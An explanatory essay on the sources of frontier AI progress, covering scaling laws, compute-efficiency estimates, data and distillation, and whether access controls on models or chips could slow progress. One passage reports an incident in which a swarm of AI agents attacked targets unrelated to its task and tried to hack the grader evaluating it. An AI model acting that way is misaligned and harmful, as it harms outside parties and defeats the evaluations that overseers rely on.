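# What drives frontier AI progress, and whether access controls could slow it

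## How frontier models are built and who can use them

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. The best-known are large language models, which take in text, code or images and write a reply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build many of them, and each company regularly replaces its best model with a stronger one. People disagree about why the newer models are stronger. Some credit more computing power, better data and better algorithms. Others credit the ways models now connect to one another, as teams, as teachers and students, or as builders of their successors. The dispute matters for policy because companies and governments can restrict who uses a model or the chips it runs on, but a restriction slows progress only if it cuts off something progress needs.

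### From raw text to a working model

To build a frontier model, a developer first gathers an immense collection of text, code and images, much of it from the internet. Staff filter out duplicates and harmful material and adjust the mix of subjects. Many developers also add synthetic data, which is text generated for training by software, often an earlier model.

The next stage, pretraining, produces a base model. The model is a neural network, which has a very large number of adjustable values called weights or parameters. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A training algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would have given that token a higher probability. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. The *International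 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which over 100 experts contributed, says that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Predicting the next token sounds like a modest goal. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what is impressive about modern AI comes from it anyway, and that the many other methods mostly harness what the predictor has already picked up. Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, which measures its base models by their pretraining loss, that is, by how badly they predict unseen text. For a text of N tokens that the model did not meet in training, the loss is

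L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually stood in position i, given all the tokens before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power L. In the example it equals 4, the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both scales.

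The unit of work in all this is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers, say. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model, and it grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of training data. (A chip's speed is a different quantity, which engineers give in FLOP per second.)

A base model continues text. It does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so the developer keeps training it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect which of two answers people prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Measuring model capabilities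 for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems, writing code, and being helpful, honest and harmless among the things models learn in this stage. RL also trains models to write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that breaks a problem into steps before the answer. Pretraining loss is a property of the base model, so it reflects none of this later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that it therefore misses at least half the picture.

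Inference is running a trained model to produce output, and inference compute is the computing power this takes. The same model can use very different amounts. A longer reasoning trace uses more inference compute and often lets the model solve a harder problem, with no change to its weights. Developers also wrap the model in scaffolding, software that gives it tools such as a web browser, a file system and a memory. The result is an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps and may call other models. For example, an agent fixing a faulty program can read the files, run the tests, edit a line, and repeat until the tests pass.

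Bengio and colleagues name three inputs to frontier progress: compute, algorithms and data. Developers use compute at every stage. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs log everything their chips do, with separate entries for research and development, inference for customers, inference for the lab's own use, and monitoring. Those entries roughly cover the ways a lab can use its compute. Data includes the text for pretraining and, later, the tasks and graders for RL. Algorithms are involved throughout, from the design of the network to the scaffolding. Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. The research group Epoch AI counts this saving together with the hardware as "effective compute".

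Human staff develop the algorithms and data by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI agents now do part of this work alongside them. This research needs a lot of compute of its own because small trials can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

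Researchers can track capability over time by testing successive base models on the same text. OpenAI does this with a held-out sample of its own code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the results. Researchers can also combine scores from many standard tests into a single scale, as Epoch AI does in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or measure the length of the tasks an agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically need for tasks at which a model succeeds half the time.

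### Three meanings of "connecting models"

People who say that progress comes from connecting models may mean any of three things, and the differences matter a lot for access controls.

The simplest approach is a multi-agent system, in which several agents, either copies of one model or different models, work together on one task. One agent might divide up the job, assign the parts to others and combine the results. The weights need not change while the team works, so any gain over a single model lasts only as long as someone pays for the inference. Such teams already act together in ways their developers did not intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, describes an incident in which a swarm of agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack into the grader that was evaluating it.

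Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers, which changes the student's weights. The two models can belong to different companies, because the student's developer needs only a supply of the teacher's answers.

A model can also do the research that produces the next model. It contributes code, experimental results and ideas, but the new model may not train on any text the older one wrote. When AI builds better AI in this way, and the better AI then does the same, Amodei and others call the process recursive self-improvement.

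In practice, teamwork between agents, distillation and automated research can overlap. A lab might use a team of agents to design, write and check the synthetic data for a successor model, which would involve all three. They still need separate names because a given control can affect one without affecting another. For example, blocking a suspicious customer may stop a rival from distilling a lab's model, while the lab's own agents continue their research.

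### Where someone can limit access

An access control is a rule or technical measure that determines who may use a model or computing power, for what purpose, how much and when. Access controls can be applied in four places.

- Outside customers mostly reach a frontier model through a chat application or through an API (application programming interface), by which outside software sends requests to a model that stays on its developer's servers. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can turn away a customer, a country or a type of question, cap the volume, hide the reasoning trace, or withhold a model altogether.
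- The lab's own staff and agents can use a model that no customer has seen. Outsiders know little about this internal use, which makes limits on it hard to check. A limit here might be a waiting period before a new model joins in research, or a ceiling on the compute for such work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
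- Some developers publish their weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model, which makes it an open-weight model. Almost all of the control lies in the decision to publish, since the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards. For a developer that keeps its weights private, the equivalent control is security against theft.
- Chips and cloud services come before any model. A developer must buy specialised chips or rent time on them from a cloud provider, and governments can restrict the sale or the rental. Such limits can reach even a developer that never touches another company's model.

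### Two views of what drives progress

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* summarizes the resource view: "The story is dominated by scale." On this view, models improve because developers train them with more compute, power and data. A fuller version adds better methods. A lab with enough chips and good researchers would keep improving its models even if it never saw the output of anyone else's. Teams of agents may be very useful, but mainly because the models in them have become strong. If this view is right, limits on outside customers' access to models should do little to slow frontier progress, and limits on chips should do more, because the decisive work happens inside well-equipped labs.

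According to the connection view, exchanges between models help drive progress. Agents that check one another's work may solve problems that none of them could solve alone. A student model can learn from its teacher what would otherwise take far more training, and a model that does research may speed up the development of its successor. If progress depends on these exchanges, limiting them should slow it, even if everyone keeps the chips they have.

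Amodei's account of 2026 partly supports each camp. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This links progress to the use of existing models, but only for automated research, which labs do internally on their own chips without needing outside API accounts. If he is right, restricting customers should do little to slow progress, but restricting a lab's use of its own models should slow it a good deal.

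The two views are also harder to tell apart than they look. When an agent invents a better training method through an exchange with others, an observer who sorts progress into compute, data and algorithms will credit the gain to algorithms and leave out the exchange. A finding that algorithms contributed a large share of some improvement is therefore compatible with either view. To tell which view is right, we would need to know how much of the improvement would have happened without the exchange, and whether the exchange extended outside the lab.

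### The frontier and those who follow it

For every control on the list, "slowing AI" could mean slowing frontier progress or slowing catch-up progress. Frontier progress raises the highest capability yet reached. Catch-up progress brings a developer to a level that already exists, or makes that level cheaper to reach. Suppose a leading lab reaches some capability in January and a rival would reach it in September. A control that holds the rival back until December slows catch-up by three months but does not slow the frontier. That delay helps if the danger comes from many developers or users having the capability, but not if it comes from the capability existing anywhere.

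Amodei estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AI above a specified capability level first appears within a jurisdiction. They argue that pacing in the United States alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. This argument holds only to the extent that the follower depends on the leader. A follower with its own chips, data and researchers could keep advancing while the leader waited, narrowing the gap.

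## How much comes from compute and how much from efficiency

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published curves on which a language model's error falls smoothly as its training compute grows. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. A widely used version, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, gives the pretraining loss L of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data:

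L = F + A/N^a + B/D^b

F is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and researchers estimate A, B, a and b from experiments. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a bigger compute budget allows more parameters, more data, or both. Because the two shrinking terms are power laws, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the gap between the loss and F by roughly the same percentage. If the first tenfold increase cuts the gap from 1.00 to 0.90, the next cuts it to 0.81 and the third to 0.73. To make steady gains from scale alone, a developer has to keep multiplying its compute.

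### Effective compute

A scaling law holds for one recipe, meaning one set of algorithms and one kind of data. Suppose an old recipe needs 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level and a new one needs 10²⁴. The compute efficiency gain is then 4, and researchers define

effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency gain

A developer who runs the new recipe on 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount the old recipe would have needed for the same result.

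Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, and this gives a simple way to divide up the credit. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency grows 3× a year. Effective compute then grows 15× a year, and compute's share of that growth on a log scale is

log 5 / (log 5 + log 3) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.48) ≈ 59%

If efficiency grows 10× a year instead, effective compute grows 50× and compute's share falls to about 41%. So two people can agree on how fast compute is growing but disagree about which factor matters more, because one thinks efficiency grows 3× a year and the other thinks it grows 10×.

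Dividing progress into compute and efficiency is an accounting choice, and it can mislead about cause. Some improvements save more compute the larger the training run, so part of what counts as efficiency would disappear if nobody scaled up. Distillation also fits this division poorly. It looks like a huge efficiency gain because researchers typically don't count the teacher model's compute. Epoch AI points out that this gain is limited, because a developer whose largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to exceed that run's capability with the same amount of compute.

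### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers infer efficiency from past models' training compute, release dates and some measure of their capability, because they can't observe it directly. Labs often keep training compute secret, and benchmarks rarely stay useful for long because models soon reach the maximum score.

One way to estimate how fast efficiency improves is to fix a capability level and track how the training compute needed to reach it falls over time. This method requires few assumptions, but few models land at any given level, so one unusual pair can give an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 5¹²-fold efficiency gain, or about 240 million-fold.

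Alternatively, researchers write an equation that relates capability to compute and time, and fit it to all the models at once. This uses more of the data, but the accuracy of the answer depends on how accurate the equation is.

The estimates that Epoch AI collected use one or both of these methods. The oldest, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, covered only pretraining and put the gain at 3× a year, which was the standard figure for a while. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues followed it with *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which put many benchmarks on a common scale so that one dataset could include both older and newer models. It estimated the gain at 6× a year by its main method, 10× by direct observation of compute requirements, and 20× by ordinary least squares. Scher and, separately, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker published further estimates in 2025. The Epoch AI post that gathered these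 estimates ends with its author's best guess of about 10× a year for all of training, including the later stages, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The last column below applies each central figure to the example in which compute grows 5× a year.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Stated range | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 59% |
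| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× | 47% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10× | 2× to 400× | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, least squares | 20× | 7× to 40× | 35% |
| Scher, 2025, overall guess | 20× | 2× to 200× | 35% |
| Epoch AI post, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 41% |

The ranges matter more than the central figures. Compute would account for about 70% of the growth at the low end of the best guess for efficiency gains, and about 29% at the high end. The author says the guess might change from day to day. A single comparison gives some support for its order of magnitude. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, which implies efficiency gains of 2× to 5× a year.

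Parker Whitfill has raised an objection that goes beyond noisy data. A statistical model in which efficiency depends only on the date assumes that all labs are equally efficient at any given moment, which they aren't. If the more efficient labs appear mostly in the later part of the dataset, differences between labs will look like progress over time, and the estimated rate of efficiency progress will be too high. If the more efficient labs also train the biggest models, some of the effect of their efficiency will be attributed to compute, and the estimated rate will be too low. Whitfill argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one published estimate. The Epoch AI post's author, who had made this assumption in a paper, concedes that the objection may be devastating.

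Most of these estimates also miss much of what happens after pretraining, because labs publish little about the compute they spend on it. This probably makes the estimated rates too low for recent models. Tuning models to do well on benchmarks can make the rates too high, because higher scores may then overstate the real gain.

### What 809 models suggest

One answer to Whitfill is to give every developer its own term in the equation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this at MIT with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models from a public leaderboard. For capability they took scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and corrected them for random guessing. Their regression is

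ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

where y is a model's score and c its training compute. The term δ is common to all models from the same period and stands for shared algorithmic progress. The term ν is common to all models from one developer, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. Whatever is left over, ε, belongs to the individual model. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which the authors use because scores flatten out near 0% and 100%.

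The fitted β is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Dividing any other effect by β converts it to an equivalent increase in compute, expressed as a power of ten. The effect for the latest period is 0.69 relative to the earliest, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so a developer in the earliest period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical model from the latest period. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain averages roughly 3.5× a year, near the lower estimates in the table. But the coefficient for the middle period is almost the same as for the latest, so nearly all of the measured shared progress had happened by the first half of 2024.

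A Shapley decomposition estimates how much of the variation in performance each factor explains. It adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, training compute explains 32% of the variation, and factors specific to individual models account for 47%. Among major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. Depending on the sample, shared progress explains between 3% and 10%, and developer effects between 14% and 34%.

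These percentages describe why models differ from one another, not why the best model gets better. To explain that improvement, Mertens and colleagues compared the top scorer in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top scorer in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The corrected score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Scaling contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, developer effects +0.3 and the model-specific term -1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict. By this accounting, compute explains more than the whole improvement. The paper's headline figure, that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, refers to the level each top model reached.

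The frontier result may not be this strong. Compute grew about 5,000-fold in the roughly nineteen months between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, while growth of 5× a year would have produced about a 13-fold increase. The difference arises largely because Llama 2 70B was not at the frontier, since OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. The comparison therefore runs from a mid-sized open model to the largest model of a richer company. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is also an outside estimate. If the true number were a tenth of that, scaling's contribution would drop from 2.9 to 2.1. When the analysis was rerun without the models that depend on such estimates, scaling remained the main source of frontier gains, but this excluded the large proprietary models that the question is mostly about.

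The paper's coefficients for larger models also imply a smaller contribution from compute. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute raises the log-odds by only 0.47. With that slope, scaling would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 improvement in log-odds, and shared progress would be equivalent to roughly 50 times the compute instead of 7.5. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the standard errors are wide, but the size of compute's lead clearly depends on which models are included in the fit.

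Even in the main analysis, efficiency matters much more below the frontier. In January 2023, the smallest major-developer model to score 15% needed about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A major developer later reached that score with 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. The reduction is about 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Shared progress and developer-specific technique contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. Developers who know how to train well can therefore soon reproduce an old capability with much less compute.

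Estimated compute efficiency varies widely between developers. The advantage over small developers is 2.3-fold for DeepSeek and 60-fold for Microsoft, whose models in the sample are mostly small. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimates are barely larger than their standard errors, so the study provides little evidence about the labs with the most closely guarded methods. Efficiency also varies widely within a single firm. After the regression controls for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is still 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, the gap is 186-fold. Some of this variation is probably due to specialisation, since a model tuned for mathematics will look inefficient on a general test and vice versa. The study also lists "teacher models" as a possible part of a developer's secret sauce, so these estimates may partly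 reflect distillation.

### Anthropic's account of its own models

By contrast, Kaplan, a pioneer of the scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

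IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes comments his co-founder McCandlish made the same day. McCandlish thinks that training compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people expect, and that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI does more algorithmic research. Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures but believes that it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, it has the kind of advantage that Mertens and colleagues could not measure precisely for Anthropic.

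The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification by McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so Anthropic has not left out the expensive part. But it covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same thread that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

Much of the apparent conflict between Kaplan's claim and the MIT result comes from differences in what they cover. The MIT data stop in March 2025, well before the 2026 Claude models behind the 10²⁶ figure. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they included those models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the biggest factor. Reasoning models have since come to dominate the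 frontier. The two sources also rely on different evidence. The MIT team compared hundreds of models from different companies on one test, partly with guessed compute figures. Kaplan can see Anthropic's actual records, which are better evidence about Anthropic but weaker evidence about other companies.

There is still disagreement about what comes next. Mertens and colleagues conclude that frontier progress may slow markedly if compute stops growing at its past rate. The 2026 Claude models are hard to reconcile with a strong version of this claim. If the estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is right, Anthropic surpassed that early-2025 model within two years using less than a fortieth as much compute. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, Anthropic used less than half as much. Epoch AI, an outside observer, had similarly noticed that capabilities improved over a year in which training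 compute hardly grew.

Compute still matters, and Kaplan still describes it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The 10²⁶ figure covers training one model and leaves out the experiments a lab runs to find better methods. Even if most of a lab's recent gains came from algorithms, it might not have been able to find those algorithms with a small cluster. A limit on the size of a single training run could therefore have quite different effects from a limit on a lab's total computing power.

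### OpenAI's loss record

Benchmark scores reflect everything a lab does to a model, while pretraining loss reflects only pretraining. The leading labs kept their pretraining losses private until November 2026, when Pachocki published those of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on the held-out sample of company code. He acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but argued that the urgent need for shared safety measures justified it.

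The loss barely fell for almost three years. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was not much better than GPT-4 on this measure, and infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the base model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and found the break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Perplexity therefore went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year.

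This is surprising given scaling laws. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the distance to the floor shrinks by a constant percentage, so the absolute drop gets smaller each year. A faster drop means either effective compute grew faster than before or the measurement changed in some way.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was making up for two years in which it had failed to scale up pretraining, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that OpenAI called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements together, and then scaled up quickly with chips it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra are long enough for this, since outsiders estimate that a very large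 training run takes three or four months. gw calls this explanation a null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. A more consequential possibility is that AI systems had begun to speed up the research itself.

Anthropic's loss curve, published in December, offers a partial test, because if the break was only OpenAI's own backlog clearing, a lab without a backlog should show no break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's updated reading that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's account of why OpenAI's break is so sharp, but it leaves some acceleration at Anthropic unexplained. METR cautions that the two curves aren't directly comparable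 because the companies used different test data. It has also widened its estimate for OpenAI to between four and ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend.

Measurement problems could account for some of the shape. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, and longer tokens are harder to guess, so a model could have improved while its loss per token stayed level. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its models improved more during the flat years than the losses show. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape may be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI itself acknowledges the held-out sample is small.

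The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of compute data. OpenAI plotted loss against date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, readers can't tell whether a lower loss came from ten times the compute, a recipe ten times as efficient, or some mixture of the two. Even a full record of compute would not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. In small-scale experiments, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that data contributed the larger part of the efficiency gain.

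### What loss leaves out

Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the publication and considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he is more sceptical of basing a limit on it.

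His main reservation is that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capabilities a great deal but left the loss almost unchanged. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a clear example from OpenAI, whose GPT-4o and reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. The wider trend is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, in the middle of OpenAI's flat years and around the time reasoning models arrived.

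That speed-up reached the labs at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that has continued since that year, splits the index by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each lab sped up once, which suggests that Anthropic's jump may have been the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year or more after OpenAI's. Unless this explanation is ruled out, the jump doesn't prove that AI-assisted research sped up progress.

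The opposite mismatch also occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break. Three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, suggested a reason in a research note that Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they use a long output, and both indices let a model write at length before it answers. A lab could therefore raise its scores for years by teaching models to reason longer, with little change in loss. It could later improve its base models while the scores continued to rise at their old pace. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. At Anthropic, loss and capability scores moved together at least once. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased model from November 2026 had a much lower loss and also scored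 well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model then publicly available.

The other reservations concern what labs would do under a limit. Lorica reports from Anthropic's response that a limit on pretraining loss alone would give labs an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings alignment problems of its own. Labs could also use the wait to look for more efficient ways to train, which such a limit would not prevent. They could then start their next training run with a backlog of improvements, much as OpenAI may have done in early 2026.

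## What the efficiency gains consist of

Estimates of efficiency gains, such as 3× or 10× a year, measure the part of progress that training compute doesn't explain. This part, often called algorithmic progress, includes new network designs, cleaner text, better tasks for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before an answer. A lab needs different resources for each, such as a large cluster, a supply of hard problems or perhaps a rival's model.

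### Architecture and training methods

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the efficiency gains to particular inventions. Ho and colleagues had estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000×. Gundlach's group began with ablations, in which a researcher reverts one component of a model to an older version, retrains the model, and measures how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss.

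On a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most components added little. The most useful one, moving a normalisation step earlier in each layer, improved efficiency by 1.87×. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four post-2017 changes predicts a combined gain of 3.55×, but reverting all four at once reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T.

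The big gain came from the Transformer itself. Its predecessor, the LSTM, reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is the training compute and 1.9 their estimate of the loss that no training removes. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the Transformer's removable loss by about 19%, and an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times the compute, for the same cut. So the Transformer's advantage grows roughly 2.4-fold each time its compute grows tenfold. In the experiments it was 7.9× at one loss threshold and 29× at a lower, harder one. At 2017 compute levels, the fitted curves put it at about 77×.

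This is a scale-dependent improvement, a method whose compute efficiency gain grows with training compute. The paper identifies one more, a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on more parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022, using a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the old advice wastes little of a small run's compute, but the wasted share grows with the size of the run.

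Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for 2023, the efficiency gain is 352× from the switch to Transformers and 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction. All other changes contribute 2.6×, including an assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Multiplied together, the gains total about 3,360×. The first two, which depend on scale, multiply to 1,309×, or 88% of the total on a log scale.

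If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions came from a couple of inventions whose benefits grew with compute budgets. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers seems to gain 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but gains nothing after the initial 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates that if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155× instead of 21,400×, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7.

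### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs. Compute budgets in 2023 were about five orders of magnitude larger. The curves fit the measured points very well, but extrapolating that far turns a small error in slope into a very large error in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. With a looser way of anchoring the curves, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The central estimate has also been revised from the 6,930× given in an earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

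There are two more reasons for caution. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper scaling curve. Scaling laws can also mislead when they are fitted to models that are too small, which is partly why Kaplan and colleagues gave the wrong advice that Chinchilla later corrected.

The claim that the advantage grows with scale is better supported than the estimate of its size. The advantage grew within the measured range, and a separate group reached a similar view using a different method. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, where three methods that help at any size together gave a gain of about 3.5×. Published estimates of the Transformer's gain at large scale range from 10× to 50×. The gain from mixture-of-experts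 may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies of it, one estimating a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain rises with compute.

Scale also affects whether researchers notice a good idea. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that researchers first tried in 2019 on models too small to be short of memory. It looked unremarkable until models grew. Tom Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at frontier scale. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of top-end chips, far more than most outsiders can get. Josephson seems right to me about who benefits, but concedes that a lab can find big improvements without a frontier-sized run for each test.

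None of this explains the most recent gains. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers happened around 2017, and the paper covers gains only up to 2023. Anthropic's 2026 models beat earlier Transformers that probably used far more compute, so their advantage can't come from scaling up an old invention.

Some reported gains may also be double-counted. Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose author admits to having no experience training language models, suggests how such a figure could be too high. Suppose a lab buys more chips, the larger cluster runs at 40% of its peak speed instead of 60%, and engineers work until it is back at 60%. The lab may record a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but an outsider estimating the lab's computing power has already counted the new chips at full value. Gains of this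 kind are also limited, because no chip can run above 100% of its peak.

### Data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments didn't measure the effect of better text. Beren Millidge has argued that this effect is large, and that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because the gains it covers are largely data progress. His main example compares two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup but performs vastly better, and Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to its larger dataset, which is much closer to the tasks people test. Labs' spending also suggests that they value data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply expert-written examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

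Part of the measured efficiency gain may come from a closer match between training data and benchmarks. Millidge likens modern models to a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam. Llama 2 might well recall more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests that. The closer match is useful where the benchmarks resemble real work and less useful elsewhere.

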